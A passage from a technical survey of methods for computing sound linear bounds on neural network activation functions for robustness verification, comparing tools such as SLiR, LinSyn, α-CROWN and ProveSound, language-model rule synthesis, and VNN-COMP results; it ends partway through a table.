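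SLiR starts with 100 gradient steps that reduce the area between the lines at each neuron, then takes 20 steps for each lower and upper output bound. In tests on six MNIST networks, it certified 360 images. It certified 340 without the restriction to useful slopes, and 346 when it optimised the slope directly instead of θ. The changes to the Piyavskii method mattered less, as SLiR still certified 356 images with the standard version.

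### SLiR and α-CROWN where formulas exist

Kern and colleagues first compared SLiR with α-CROWN on networks with six layers of 500 neurons, using 100 MNIST images and allowing each pixel to change by up to 8/255. Each cell gives the number of certified images before and after slope optimisation.

| Method | Sigmoid | Tanh | ELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 27, then 33 | 10, then 20 | not supported |
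| SLiR with enclosing functions | 29, then 31 | 16, then 21 | 62, then 64 |
| SLiR with formulas | 29, then 33 | 16, then 21 | 62, then 64 |

SLiR starts with better lines, but optimisation removes nearly all of its advantage. With the formulas, SLiR ties with α-CROWN on sigmoid and certifies one more image on tanh. With the enclosing functions, it certifies two fewer sigmoid images than α-CROWN. Including optimisation, α-CROWN took 3,185 seconds on sigmoid and 3,579 on tanh, while SLiR with formulas took about 4,960 on each. For these two functions, the hand-made rules are still competitive once the verifier optimises them.

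Kern and colleagues also looked for individual ranges on which α-CROWN's starting lines are poor. They give one tanh example in which its lines enclose an area of 7.48, compared with 4.54 for SLiR's, and show similar cases for GELU. α-CROWN has hand-made rules for both functions, so even lines designed by an expert can leave more area than necessary. α-CROWN later adjusts its lines, so the final bound may still be good.

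### All the tools on six newer functions

The main comparison uses convolutional networks with six activation functions: Swish; GELU; log-log; Mish, x·tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)); LiSHT, x·tanh(x); and AtanSq, arctan(x)² − x. The table gives the number of certified images out of 100, with misclassified images counted as not certified. The third column gives the number of images on which an attack found no counterexample, which is an upper bound on the number any sound verifier could certify. The example-guided tool is an earlier program by Paulsen and Wang that computes its bounds in advance. The α-CROWN figures are those after optimisation.

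| Function | Data | Attack failed | LinSyn | SOL | Example-guided | α-CROWN | SLiR, initial | SLiR, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtanSq | MNIST | 88 | – | – | 16 | 3 | 18 | 25 |
| GELU | MNIST | 92 | 72 | 73 | 70 | 70 | 72 | 75 |
| LiSHT | MNIST | 95 | – | – | 11 | 9 | 81 | 86 |
| Log-log | MNIST | 85 | 23 | 24 | – | – | 23 | 32 |
| Mish | MNIST | 92 | – | – | 28 | 6 | 63 | 66 |
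| Swish | MNIST | 86 | 76 | 76 | 74 | 47 | 76 | 76 |
| AtanSq | CIFAR-10 | 59 | – | – | 14 | 3 | 15 | 16 |
| GELU | CIFAR-10 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 21 |
| LiSHT | CIFAR-10 | 56 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-log | CIFAR-10 | 39 | 27 | 27 | – | – | 26 | 28 |
| Mish | CIFAR-10 | 60 | – | – | 19 | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Swish | CIFAR-10 | 61 | 23 | 24 | 23 | 5 | 23 | 23 |

A dash doesn't always mean that a method can't handle the function. Kern and colleagues took SOL's results from its paper. LinSyn's published code has no module for AtanSq, LiSHT or Mish, although the method needs only a function's definition. On the log-log networks, α-CROWN failed numerically.

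The abstract's claim of up to 7.8 times more verified properties matches the result for LiSHT on MNIST, where SLiR certified 86 images and the next best tool certified 11. The differences are much smaller where LinSyn and SOL have results. SLiR's initial lines do about as well as theirs, and on Swish for CIFAR-10, SOL certified one more image than SLiR, even after SLiR's optimisation.

The GELU results show how much an expert rule can achieve. In LinSyn's tests, auto_LiRPA decomposed GELU and certified 1% of the MNIST images. With a hand-made rule for GELU, α-CROWN certified 64 of the same 100 images before optimisation and 70 after. For Swish, which has no such rule, α-CROWN certified 34 images before optimisation, the same share as auto_LiRPA in 2022, and only 47 after.

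No tool certified any image on the CIFAR-10 network with LiSHT, although the attack failed on 56 images. Kern and colleagues don't explain this. SLiR's lines work well for LiSHT on MNIST, so the cause may lie in the larger network, such as errors that grow from layer to layer. Better lines at single neurons may not be enough to fix it.

### What optimisation costs

Across the six MNIST networks, optimisation raised SLiR's total from 333 to 360 images and its running time from 1.2 to 10.1 hours. On CIFAR-10, the total rose from 103 to 108 images and the time from 0.9 to 29.9 hours. Most of the improvement over decomposition therefore came from the initial lines. Log-log on MNIST gained the most from optimisation, rising from 23 to 32 images.

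After optimisation, SLiR took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as α-CROWN on four of the MNIST networks. It was faster on Mish, especially on CIFAR-10, where it took 18,806 seconds and α-CROWN took 76,707. Decomposing Mish adds many operations to the graph, which makes back-substitution much slower.

LinSyn took 1,338 seconds for Swish on MNIST in the same tests, though Kern and colleagues had to replace one of its software modules, which may have affected the time. Repeating LinSyn's procedure for all 40 optimisation steps would take about 15 hours, compared with 1.6 hours for SLiR.

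### What the user still has to supply

Kern and colleagues needed 154 lines of code for the functions that take 1,340 in α-CROWN. Adding a new function requires either a formula for its critical points or a Lipschitz constant. SLiR handles only functions of one variable, so a verifier still has to combine its bounding lines with bounding planes for the products in LSTM cells and attention. LinSyn and SOL can bound functions of several variables directly, but only LinSyn was tested on them.

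The little work left to the user has to be done correctly. A Lipschitz constant that is too small can make the lines unsound in both SOL and SLiR, and so can a wrong formula. The main text of the SLiR paper contains such an error for tanh. The critical points for slope m are x = artanh(±√(1 − m)), but the paper prints arctan instead of artanh. The derivation in its appendix is correct.

A program that followed the misprint would return unsound lines. For slope 0.62 on the range from −0.5 to 1.75, the upper line should touch tanh at x = 0.719 and have offset 0.171. With arctan, the program would evaluate tanh at 0.552 and get an offset of 0.160, which puts the line 0.011 below the curve at x = 0.719. LinSyn would catch such a mistake because dReal checks the finished line against the function's definition.

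## Generating a reusable bounding rule and proving it once

LinSyn calls a solver to prove each line for one input range, so the next neuron needs another call. The hand-made rules for sigmoid were proved once, on paper, for every range, and a verifier only has to evaluate a few formulas. Researchers have also tried to automate this kind of rule by having a program find the formulas, prove them, or both.

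### One range or every range

The lines for a single range consist of four numbers, and their soundness is a claim about x alone. In a bounding rule, the four numbers become four functions of l and u, and the claim covers all three variables:

> A_l(l, u)·x + B_l(l, u) ≤ σ(x) ≤ A_u(l, u)·x + B_u(l, u) for all l ≤ u and all x in [l, u]

A rule can be sound on one range and unsound on another. Suppose a rule for sigmoid always returns the tangent at the midpoint of the range as the upper line. On the range from −1 to 3.5, this is the best possible upper line. On the range from −3.5 to 1, the rule returns the tangent at −1.25, which is only 0.61 at x = 1, below sigmoid's value of 0.73. The values l = −3.5, u = 1 and x = 1 are therefore a counterexample to the rule.

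Proving that a bounding rule is sound for every range [l, u] is harder than proving it for one range, because the coefficients are usually nonlinear functions of l and u. Even the slope of a chord, (σ(u) − σ(l))/(u − l), contains the activation function twice and a division. But each activation function needs only one proof, and the verifier doesn't need a solver while it runs.

### Learning where the tangent touches

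Paulsen and Wang's example-guided tool generates such a rule for any differentiable activation function with a Lipschitz constant, covering input ranges between −10 and 10. The tool treats each range as a point (l, u) in the plane and divides the plane into squares with sides of 0.25, about 3,200 of which contain valid ranges. For each square, it uses either a chord or a tangent as the template for the upper line and adds a constant upward shift. Applying the same procedure to −σ gives the lower lines.

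To choose a template for a square, the tool samples ranges from the square and looks for points where the chord falls below the function. If it finds no such points in more than half of the ranges, it uses the chord. Otherwise it uses a tangent and has to learn a function g(l, u) that returns the tangent point.

The training examples come from a linear program like LinSyn's. For each line the program returns, the tool searches for a tangent with the same slope and discards the example if the intercepts differ by more than 0.01. It fits a linear formula in l and u and a ReLU network with 50 hidden neurons, and keeps whichever has the lower error.

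Learning the tangent point is easier than learning the coefficients directly. For sigmoid with l ≥ 0, the best tangent point is the midpoint (l + u)/2, which is linear in l and u, while the slope of the tangent there is nonlinear.

A learned tangent can still be unsound, so the last step corrects it. IbexOpt, an optimisation program based on interval arithmetic, computes a proven upper limit on

> σ(x) − (A_u(l, u)·x + B_u(l, u))

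over all ranges in the square and all x in them. It does this by splitting the region into smaller boxes, much as dReal does. The tool raises the line by this limit, which makes it sound on the whole square, however poor the learned function is.

For example, take the square with l between −2 and −1.75 and u between 3.5 and 3.75, and suppose the tool has learned to use the tangent to sigmoid at the midpoint of each range. On the range from −1.75 to 3.75, the tangent at 1 is sound. On the range from −2 to 3.5, the tangent at 0.75 has height 0.080 at x = −2, where sigmoid is 0.119. This violation of 0.039 is the largest in the square, so the tool has to raise every line in the square by at least 0.039, including those that were already sound. With smaller squares, a violation on one range loosens the bounds on fewer others.

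The chord template also needs a minimum range width. As u approaches l, its slope approaches 0/0, and interval arithmetic can't give a finite limit. Paulsen and Wang therefore prove the rule only for ranges at least 0.01 wide. A verifier can first widen a narrower range to 0.01, because lines that are sound on a range are sound on every part of it.

During verification, the tool rounds l down and u up to multiples of 0.25 to find the right square, then evaluates the stored formula at the actual l and u. If a range extends beyond −10 or 10, the tool falls back on a plain interval computed by dReal. For Swish on the range from −1 to 11, the bounds are horizontal lines at about −0.27 and 11.

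### What the precomputed rules achieved

Paulsen and Wang tested the tool inside auto_LiRPA on Swish, GELU, Mish, LiSHT and AtanSq, with the same network sizes and perturbations as in LinSyn's image tests. On every network, it proved more images robust than auto_LiRPA's decomposition did. They also report output sets two to ten times smaller. They measure an output set's size by the volume of a box with one dimension per class, so with ten classes even a tenfold reduction makes each output range only about 21% narrower on average.

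Later tests by Kern and colleagues show how much precision the tool loses by preparing its lines in advance. On the MNIST networks with GELU and Swish, the number of images it certified was within two of LinSyn's. With Mish and LiSHT, it certified fewer than half as many images as SLiR did with its initial lines. The fallback could explain part of this difference if many input ranges extended beyond −10 or 10. Large shifts within some squares could also explain part of it.

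### Writing a rule that a solver can check

Paulsen and Wang's proof procedure works on rules that their program generates. *ConstraintFlow* (Avaljot Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) introduced a language in which people can write their own rules. A complete verifier takes tens of lines in ConstraintFlow, compared with thousands in existing libraries.

A ConstraintFlow program first declares what the verifier records for each neuron, which for DeepPoly is an interval and two linear bounds. The program then gives a rule for each operation, with separate cases depending on l and u, and states the order in which the verifier processes the neurons. The rules describe one representative neuron. Running them one neuron at a time would be far too slow, so *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) presents a compiler for them.

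ProveSound, which Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, built for this language, checks whether each rule is sound. For ReLU on a range that crosses zero, one of the claims it has to prove is

> if l < 0 < u, l ≤ x ≤ u and y = max(0, x), then y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

ProveSound passes the negation of this claim to Z3, an SMT solver, with l, u and x as unknowns. If Z3 proves that no values satisfy the negation, the upper line is sound on every range. If it finds such values, they form a counterexample. The proof is short here because multiplying by u − l, which is positive, reduces the claim to x ≤ u when x is positive, and to l ≤ x otherwise.

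Multiplying out also leaves only polynomials, so Z3's problem is decidable over the real numbers. This means an algorithm can always settle it, although the worst-case running time grows extremely fast.

Weighted sums are harder because the number of inputs differs from network to network. ProveSound represents the relevant part of an arbitrary network with symbolic neurons, up to a chosen maximum per layer. Back-substitution adds a loop whose length depends on the network, so the programmer supplies a property that should hold throughout the loop, such as "the current expression is at most the neuron's value". ProveSound checks that the property holds at the start and that each substitution preserves it. The same induction justifies back-substitution in a handwritten proof, and it works for any number of layers.

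### What ProveSound can prove

Singh, Sarita and colleagues checked the rules of seven existing verifiers, including DeepPoly, CROWN and DeepZ. The rules cover operations including ReLU, addition, multiplication, the maximum of several inputs and weighted sums. For weighted sums, they measured proof times with up to 8,192 neurons per layer. They also wrote and proved rules for five functions that they say existing verifiers didn't support: absolute value, ReLU6, HardTanh, HardSigmoid and HardSwish. The reported times for these proofs range from 0.2 to 5.3 seconds, but some exactly match those for other operations in a neighbouring table and are probably copying errors.

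Programmers often change a published verifier to make it faster, and the original proof may not cover the changed version. Singh, Sarita and colleagues therefore proved that two modified forms of DeepPoly are sound. One stops back-substitution after two layers, and the other reuses bounds from earlier layers. Checking the rule for weighted sums took less than three seconds for each form.

ProveSound also found errors that the researchers had randomly inserted into correct rules, usually in a fraction of a second. This test doesn't measure how often published rules contain errors.

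Its proofs don't cover rounding, because Z3 works with exact real numbers. An accepted rule can therefore still return unsound lines in floating-point arithmetic, as DeepPoly's designers found for sigmoid chords.

A proven rule can also be very loose. HardSwish is 0 up to −3, x(x + 3)/6 between −3 and 3, and x from there on. For ranges that start below −3 and end above 0, the printed upper line omits the division by u − l from the chord's slope, so it is sound but too steep. On the range from −4 to 2, it reaches a height of 10 at x = 2, where HardSwish is 1.67. ProveSound could not flag this error because it doesn't check tightness.

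The largest gap in coverage is sigmoid and tanh. Programmers can write rules for them in ConstraintFlow, but Singh, Sarita and colleagues did not try to prove those rules sound, because the problem may be undecidable once it includes exponentials. Softmax also contains exponentials. The planes for products in attention should be provable, since their soundness depends only on polynomials.

### Letting a language model propose the rules

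*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, by Qiuhan Gu and two of ProveSound's designers, adds a language model that writes the rules. The prompt contains the grammar of ConstraintFlow, a description of DeepPoly, and finished rules for the absolute value and weighted sums. The model returns several candidates. A program checks their syntax and types, and a second model repairs those that fail. ProveSound then proves a candidate sound or returns counterexamples, which go into the next prompt with the best candidate so far.

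Gu and colleagues demonstrate the loop on HardSigmoid, which is 0 up to x = −3, (x + 3)/6 between −3 and 3, and 1 above 3. An early candidate from the model Llama 4 Maverick used the chord as both the lower and the upper line when the range extends past both corners. On the range from −4 to 4, the chord is x/8 + 1/2. It lies 0.125 above the function at x = −3, so it is not a valid lower line, and 0.125 below the function at x = 3, so it is not a valid upper line either.

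To compare unsound candidates, the program samples points from each counterexample range and multiplies the violation at each point by a weight. Points where the function is steep get slightly larger weights, and the weights for a range add up to 1. A candidate's penalty is its largest weighted violation. For the range from −4 to 4, the largest is 0.125 × 0.114 = 0.014. Two other ranges give 0.023 and 0.019, so the penalty is 0.023.

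This cost can rank violations in the wrong order. Sampling every integer from −100 to 100 would spread the weights over 201 points, so the chord's violation of 0.485 at x = −3 would add only about 0.003 to the cost. Such mistakes can mislead the search but can't make it accept an unsound rule, because the program succeeds only when a candidate passes the soundness check.

Another candidate was correct on the range from −4 to 4, where its lower line was (x + 3)/7 and its upper line was (x + 4)/7. It failed when the range contained only the left corner, because the slope of its upper line had an extra factor of l. On the range from −4 to 2, the upper line was −0.28 at x = 1.5, where HardSigmoid is 0.75, and the checker returned that point as a counterexample.

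Gu and colleagues also prove that the search converges if every accepted step lowers the cost by at least 0.0001. With an initial cost of 0.023, it would need at most 230 such steps. The theorem doesn't guarantee success, because the language model may fail to produce a better candidate. In practice, the program stops after a fixed number of attempts.

### Which models needed feedback

Gu and colleagues compared four models on HardSigmoid. GPT-5 found a sound rule without needing any counterexamples, and GPT-4o needed several rounds. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed many more repairs and counterexamples. The researchers ran each task several times and reported the best run, so the results don't show how often each model succeeds.

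They chose HardSigmoid because they believed the literature had no rule for it, so GPT-5 could not have memorised one. But the ProveSound paper had presented a proven HardSigmoid rule for DeepPoly seven months earlier. For HardSwish, the prompt included the helper functions from ProveSound's rule, which are part of the answer. GPT-5 may still have worked out the HardSigmoid rule itself, but the experiment can't establish that.

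The ablation study used only Llama 4 Maverick. With the full system, the model reached sound rules within a few rounds. Without the cost function, it relied only on feedback from the repair step, and most candidates were valid programs but unsound. Without the repair step as well, many candidates were not valid programs. If removing the cost function also meant that the model received no counterexamples, the study can't separate the effects of the two.

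### Sound rules that are too loose to use

The search ends at the first sound rule, and the cost function doesn't reward tightness. The rule that GPT-5 produced for sigmoid shows the consequences. Its lines depend only on which side of zero the range lies:

| Range | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| Below zero | 0.25x + 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Above zero | 0.5 | 0.25x + 0.5 |
| Across zero | 0 | 1 |

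The lines are sound, but on the range from −1 to 3.5 they leave a gap of 1, compared with 0.57 for DeepPoly, 0.18 for CROWN and 0.70 for a plain interval. On the range from 5 to 6, where sigmoid only rises from 0.993 to 0.998, the average gap is 1.375. Gu and colleagues don't report certification results for this rule.

For the other functions, they measured the share of correctly classified images that GPT-5's rules certified. The table covers their fully connected and convolutional MNIST networks, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.005.

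| Function | Networks | Certified, GPT-5's rule | Certified, hand-made rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7 | 86–100% | the same |
| HardTanh | 4 | 18–95% | the same |
| ReLU6 | 11 | 51–100% | not compared |
| HardSigmoid | 6 | 21–100% | not compared |
| HardSwish | 3 | 16–27% | not compared |
| GELU | 10 | 46–100% | not compared |
| ELU | 1 | 14% | not compared |

The evidence that the generated rules match hand-made ones comes only from ReLU and HardTanh. The figures agree exactly because GPT-5's rules are mathematically the same as the hand-made ones but written differently. Gu and colleagues list no hand-made rules for the remaining functions. However, ProveSound's designers had already written and proved rules for ReLU6, HardSigmoid and HardSwish in the same language, and Shi and colleagues had derived lines for GELU by hand. Comparing GPT-5's rules with these would have shown whether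 the generated rules were competitive.

High percentages alone are weak evidence of tight lines. The permitted change is only about a sixth of the 8/255 used in LinSyn's MNIST tests. The HardSigmoid results are also odd, with about 22% certified on the three-layer networks and 100% on the nine-layer ones. Poorly trained deep networks could produce this pattern, because a network that gives nearly the same answer for every image is trivially robust. The table doesn't list the networks' accuracy, which would help to show whether this happened.

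### How GELU reaches the solver

ConstraintFlow relies on Z3, which can't handle the function Φ in GELU's definition, x·Φ(x), so Gu and colleagues checked the rules for GELU, ELU and sigmoid by hand and supplied the counterexamples. GPT-5 needed more feedback on these functions than on the piecewise linear ones, so the loop depended most on human experts for the hardest functions.

The resulting GELU rule uses 0.5x as the lower line on every range. Its upper line is 0 for negative ranges, x for positive ranges and the chord for ranges that cross zero. These lines are all sound. The chord is an upper bound because GELU(x)/x = Φ(x) increases with x, so GELU lies on or below the two segments that join its endpoints to the origin. The chord passes above the origin, so it lies on or above both segments.

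The same rule also returns an interval, but computes it incorrectly. Gu and colleagues treat GELU as always increasing and take its values at l and u as its smallest and largest outputs. On the range from −3 to 0, these values are −0.004 and 0, but GELU falls to about −0.17 in between. DeepPoly's full back-substitution doesn't use this interval, so the certified shares may still be valid. A verifier that stopped back-substitution early could use the interval and produce an invalid proof.

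The lines are loose on many ranges. From 0 to 4, the average gap between the lower line 0.5x and the upper line x is 1, about nine times the best pair's average gap of 0.11.

GELU rules can be checked automatically. IbexOpt already handled GELU for every range in Paulsen and Wang's squares, and Singh, Sarita and colleagues suggest extending ProveSound with decision procedures like those dReal uses. Even Z3 could be enough for the chord. The proof relies only on Φ increasing, so a programmer could replace Φ(l), Φ(x) and Φ(u) with three unknowns in increasing order, which leaves a claim about polynomials. The same encoding would work for Swish, because sigmoid also increases.

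## The case for automating bound design, premise by premise

When Paulsen and Wang introduced LinSyn, they argued that programs should take over the design of linear bounds. Their argument has five premises:

1. Network designers keep adopting new activation functions.
2. Each new function needs bounds that an expert derives and proves by hand, which is slow and invites mistakes.
3. Expert bounds can still be looser than necessary.
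4. Decomposition works for any formula built from supported operations, but its bounds are loose.
5. A program can compute sound and tight bounds from the function's definition, fast enough for use in a verifier.

Even if all five premises are true, automation might not be worth the effort. If three or four functions covered nearly every network, experts could bound each one once and everyone else could reuse the bounds. So the argument depends on which operations networks contain and how loose each method's bounds are for those operations.

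### Activation functions in use

Models such as GPT and LLaMA use GELU and Swish, which shows that practice has moved beyond ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. Kern and colleagues also name two object detectors that use Swish or a variant of it, YOLOv4 and the larger versions of YOLOv7. These examples are weaker evidence that new functions keep coming into use, because they all involve just two families of functions. The latest examples date from 2023, so they can't show whether the models of 2025 and 2026 use newer functions.

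Learned activation functions are a better argument for automation. Kern and colleagues mention physics-informed neural networks, which approximate solutions to physical equations and can adapt their activation functions during training. Each trained network can then have its own function, so no expert can prepare bounds for it in advance. But if training only stretches a known function, as in tanh(ax), the known rule still works after a change of variable, just as the rule for sigmoid gives one for tanh.

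### What the competition benchmarks contain

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run verifiers on the same problems under the same time limits. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, 24 of them in the main track. Each benchmark is a set of related problems.

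| Nonlinear operations listed | Benchmarks in the main track | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, once with max-pooling | 15 | 2,580 |
| Sigmoid, once with sine and cosine | 4 | 407 |
| Vision transformers | 3 | 281 |
| Sign function, with max-pooling | 1 | 45 |
| Convolutional networks, activation not listed | 1 | 60 |

About three quarters of the problems therefore come from benchmarks where a verifier needs no rule for a curved function. Ladner and colleagues list no tanh, LSTM, GELU or Swish. Some of the transformers could contain GELU that the table doesn't list, and four benchmarks in the smaller second track have no description yet.

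This shows what verifiers can handle more than what developers use, so it is weaker support than it appears for the objection that a few functions cover most networks. A benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it, and they have little reason to vote for networks that their tools can't read. One entrant, Bright, finished seventh even though it supports only ReLU in fully connected and convolutional networks.

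### Choosing a network that is easy to verify

A developer who wants a certificate could avoid functions that are hard to bound. The team behind α,β-CROWN did something similar in two of its VNN-COMP benchmarks. In one, a controller has to keep a simulated drone stable. The equations of motion contain sines and cosines, so the team trained a small ReLU network to approximate them and verified the controller together with that network. In the other, the team replaced layer normalisation in vision transformers with batch normalisation, which needs no bounds because it uses fixed numbers after training and is therefore linear.

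Both changes make verification easier but alter what the proof covers. A proof about the approximated drone guarantees nothing about the original equations unless someone also bounds the approximation error. The modified transformers are also small, with two or three layers, and are about 60% accurate on CIFAR-10.

The objection is strongest when the same team trains and verifies a network, and the network loses little accuracy with the easier function. It doesn't apply when someone has to verify a finished model such as LLaMA, because retraining it with ReLU would produce a different model.

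### How much work a new function takes

Paulsen and Wang point out that the bounds for each common group of functions were "worthy of publication", as evidence of how much effort hand-made bounds take. Singh, Sarita and colleagues write that often only a small group of experts develops verifiers, because the soundness proofs require so much experience.

Swish dates from 2017, but α-CROWN still had no rule for bounding it as a whole when Kern and colleagues tested the method for their 2026 paper. The delay may be due more to lack of demand than to difficulty, since Swish rarely appears in verification benchmarks.

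New settings can also require new bounds for old functions. Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, want to verify a network without its owner revealing the weights or the other party revealing the input. The two parties compute on encoded shares of the numbers, and neither party can see a neuron's input range. A rule that first asks whether l or u is positive then needs an expensive cryptographic comparison at every neuron. Song and colleagues avoid this by giving both ReLU lines the same slope and computing it with one formula for all cases:

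> slope = max(0, u) / (max(0, u) + max(0, −l) + 0.0001)

Their system supports only fully connected ReLU networks. They write that sigmoid and tanh would need new formulas without branches, and that attention would first need more mature linear bounds. So people may have to derive bounds again, even for functions whose bounds experts settled years ago. LinSyn wouldn't remove this work, because it needs l and u before it can call its solver. A generated rule that covers every range would be more useful, if it also avoids branches.

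Writing the code now takes much less work. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had the programming agent Claude Code write Vibecheck, the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026, over two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems in the main track, compared with 3,164 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, and Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results for it. However, Bak had already built another verifier, and Vibecheck relies largely on known methods, including slope optimisation for ReLU. Its success shows that an expert can now produce a competitive verifier quickly, but it is weaker evidence that a language model can derive and prove bounds for an unfamiliar function.

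### Soundness errors in verifiers

There is good evidence that verifiers contain errors, but much less that hand-made bounds cause them. Eight of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026 have at least one entry in a count of incorrect results, which also includes missing counterexamples:

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
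| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

Agate's developer reports a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, which is unrelated to bounds. SobolBox infers some of its "proved" answers from samples, so its designer already describes these answers as unsound. Ladner and colleagues don't give causes for the other errors. Most of the problems involve only ReLU, so the counts provide little evidence about the bounds for curved functions.

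If a verifier wrongly claims a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the error may go unnoticed. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with networks that contain planted counterexamples, so any claim that these networks are robust must be false. The networks are trained to make the counterexamples hard to find with the usual attacks. The benchmark exposed bugs in several leading verifiers.

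The competition has since used versions of this benchmark. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem in that year's version had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug. The original benchmark covers several activation functions, but the competition versions contain only ReLU, so they could reveal a mistake in back-substitution or branching but not an unsound linear bound for sigmoid.

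The privacy-preserving verifier contains a clearer example of a faulty bounding rule. The constant 0.0001 in the slope formula prevents division by zero, but it also makes the upper line slightly too flat. On the range from −2 to 2, the slope is 0.4999875 instead of 0.5. The line starts at zero at x = −2, so it reaches 1.99995 at x = 2, below ReLU's value of 2.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that this could change a result when the margin is very close to zero, and leave a provably sound version for future work. They found no such change in their experiments, even with a constant 1,000 times larger. By their own calculation, the lines are never off by more than the constant, so in exact arithmetic, raising every upper line by 0.0001 makes it sound. A solver such as Z3 could have found the fault, because the formula contains only arithmetic and maxima.

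This example shows a need for automated checking, which doesn't require automated design. ProveSound can check a rule that a person wrote, although it proves the mathematics, not the code that implements it. Singh, Sarita and colleagues explain that libraries such as auto_LiRPA are too large and complex for general program verifiers. LinSyn has an advantage here because its solver checks the finished line, but hand-made lines could go through the same check.

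### Rounding

Even with sound lines everywhere, a result can be wrong because back-substitution rounds its intermediate values. Song and colleagues derive how the error in the coefficients can grow from one layer to the next:

> new error ≤ (size of the layer's weights) × (old error) + new rounding error

Here the size of the weights is the largest sum of absolute weights into any neuron. If it is 2 in every layer, an early rounding error can grow up to about a thousandfold over ten layers. The measured error also grew with depth. Compared with the ordinary verifier, the average relative error in the final bound was about 0.0000001 on the smallest network and 0.0017 on a ten-layer one. The two verifiers still agreed on every tested input, including ones near the boundary. These figures come from fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of binary digits after the point, so they don't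 carry over directly to ordinary floating-point verifiers.

The same problem affects the rules of VNN-COMP. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it could both count as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the network's output misses its constraints by up to 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers don't use that counterexample to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues concede that no fixed rule can settle such borderline cases for every implementation, because verifiers usually treat the network's numbers as exact, while the network runs on rounded ones.

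Synthesis doesn't solve the problem of rounding errors. LinSyn leaves a margin of about one millionth between its line and the function. With 32-bit numbers, neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are already about one millionth apart, so a multiplication and an addition can use up the whole margin. The verifier PyRAT accounts for rounding, but its developers claim this only for ordinary processors, not for graphics cards.

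### How much tightness is at stake

Expert bounds may indeed be loose, but for sigmoid and tanh this is a weak reason to automate. Although Paulsen and Wang cite a tripling of precision, the median gain in a like-for-like comparison is 12%. After slope optimisation, the hand-made rules do about as well as SLiR.

Splitting can also make up for loose bounds. SuperSimple, an intentionally basic entrant in VNN-COMP, searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting any ranges. It proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound and other refinements. The comparison exaggerates the effect of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics card and some benchmarks leave out problems that CROWN can solve on its own. Moreover, most of the gain comes from ReLU networks, where a single split makes the function exactly linear,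 which no number of splits can do for a curved function.

Decomposition loosens the bounds a lot for GELU and Swish, which use the same input more than once, but only a little for the products in a standard LSTM. SwiGLU, LLaMA's variant of Swish, falls between these cases. It multiplies the Swish of one weighted sum, x, by a second weighted sum, y. The table gives the average gap between the best lower and upper planes each method allows when x is between −1.5 and 5.5, the range used earlier for Swish, and y is between −1 and 1.

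| Method | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Bound the whole function at once | 5.75 |
| Bound Swish as a whole, then the product | 5.76 |
| Decompose Swish too, then bound the product | 6.79 |

Bounding the product separately barely widens the gap here. Decomposing Swish as well widens it by 18%. For Swish alone on the same range, decomposition left a gap four times as large as the smallest possible one. The difference is much smaller in SwiGLU because the multiplication by y already accounts for most of the gap. The looseness of the Swish lines would matter more if y varied little and stayed away from zero. So a tool that handles only functions of one variable, such as SLiR, could provide nearly everything SwiGLU needs, but the improvement for a language model could be much smaller than the results on Swish image classifiers suggest.

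### Whether synthesis is fast and trustworthy enough

Paulsen and Wang report that LinSyn typically needs less than a hundredth of a second per pair of bounds. That was fast enough for their tests, but the best verifiers in VNN-COMP split a problem into many cases. Whenever a split narrows a neuron's range, getting tighter lines requires another call to the solver. The old lines remain sound, but keeping them loses part of the benefit of splitting. SLiR and the example-guided tool largely avoid this problem because they do most of their proof work in advance.

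An error in the solver could make LinSyn accept an unsound line. But hand-made bounds also require trust, in a proof on paper and in separate code for each function. LinSyn's users instead have to trust one solver, which many people use for other purposes. A solver based on interval arithmetic could also record the pieces into which it divided the range, so that a much smaller program could recheck the gap on every piece without repeating the search. Ladner and colleagues name a related long-term goal for VNN-COMP, which is to require tools to produce proofs for the properties they claim to have verified.

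SLiR and SOL don't need a solver, but the Lipschitz constant they usually rely on limits which functions they can handle. The sign function in the traffic-sign benchmark jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so it has no Lipschitz constant on any range that contains zero. An expert can bound it easily because it takes only two values.

### Operations with many inputs

LinSyn's definition allows any number of inputs, but the number of sample points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Softmax over a 32-word sentence has 32 inputs, so a grid with only two sample values per input would contain more than four billion points. The solver would also have to divide a 32-dimensional box into pieces. Paulsen and Wang tested only functions of one and two variables.

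Applying synthesis to each step of softmax separately is feasible but would gain little, because the best lines for the exponential and the reciprocal are already known. Much of the progress on softmax came from rewriting the formula, and current synthesis tools take the formula as given. Better lines for a single square wouldn't help much with layer normalisation either, because the problem there is that the verifier bounds the squares separately.

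### Where the argument goes through

The case for synthesis is strongest for curved functions of one variable that use their input several times and have no hand-made rule. Examples include Swish, Mish and functions that a network learns during training.

| Operation | Case for automated design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
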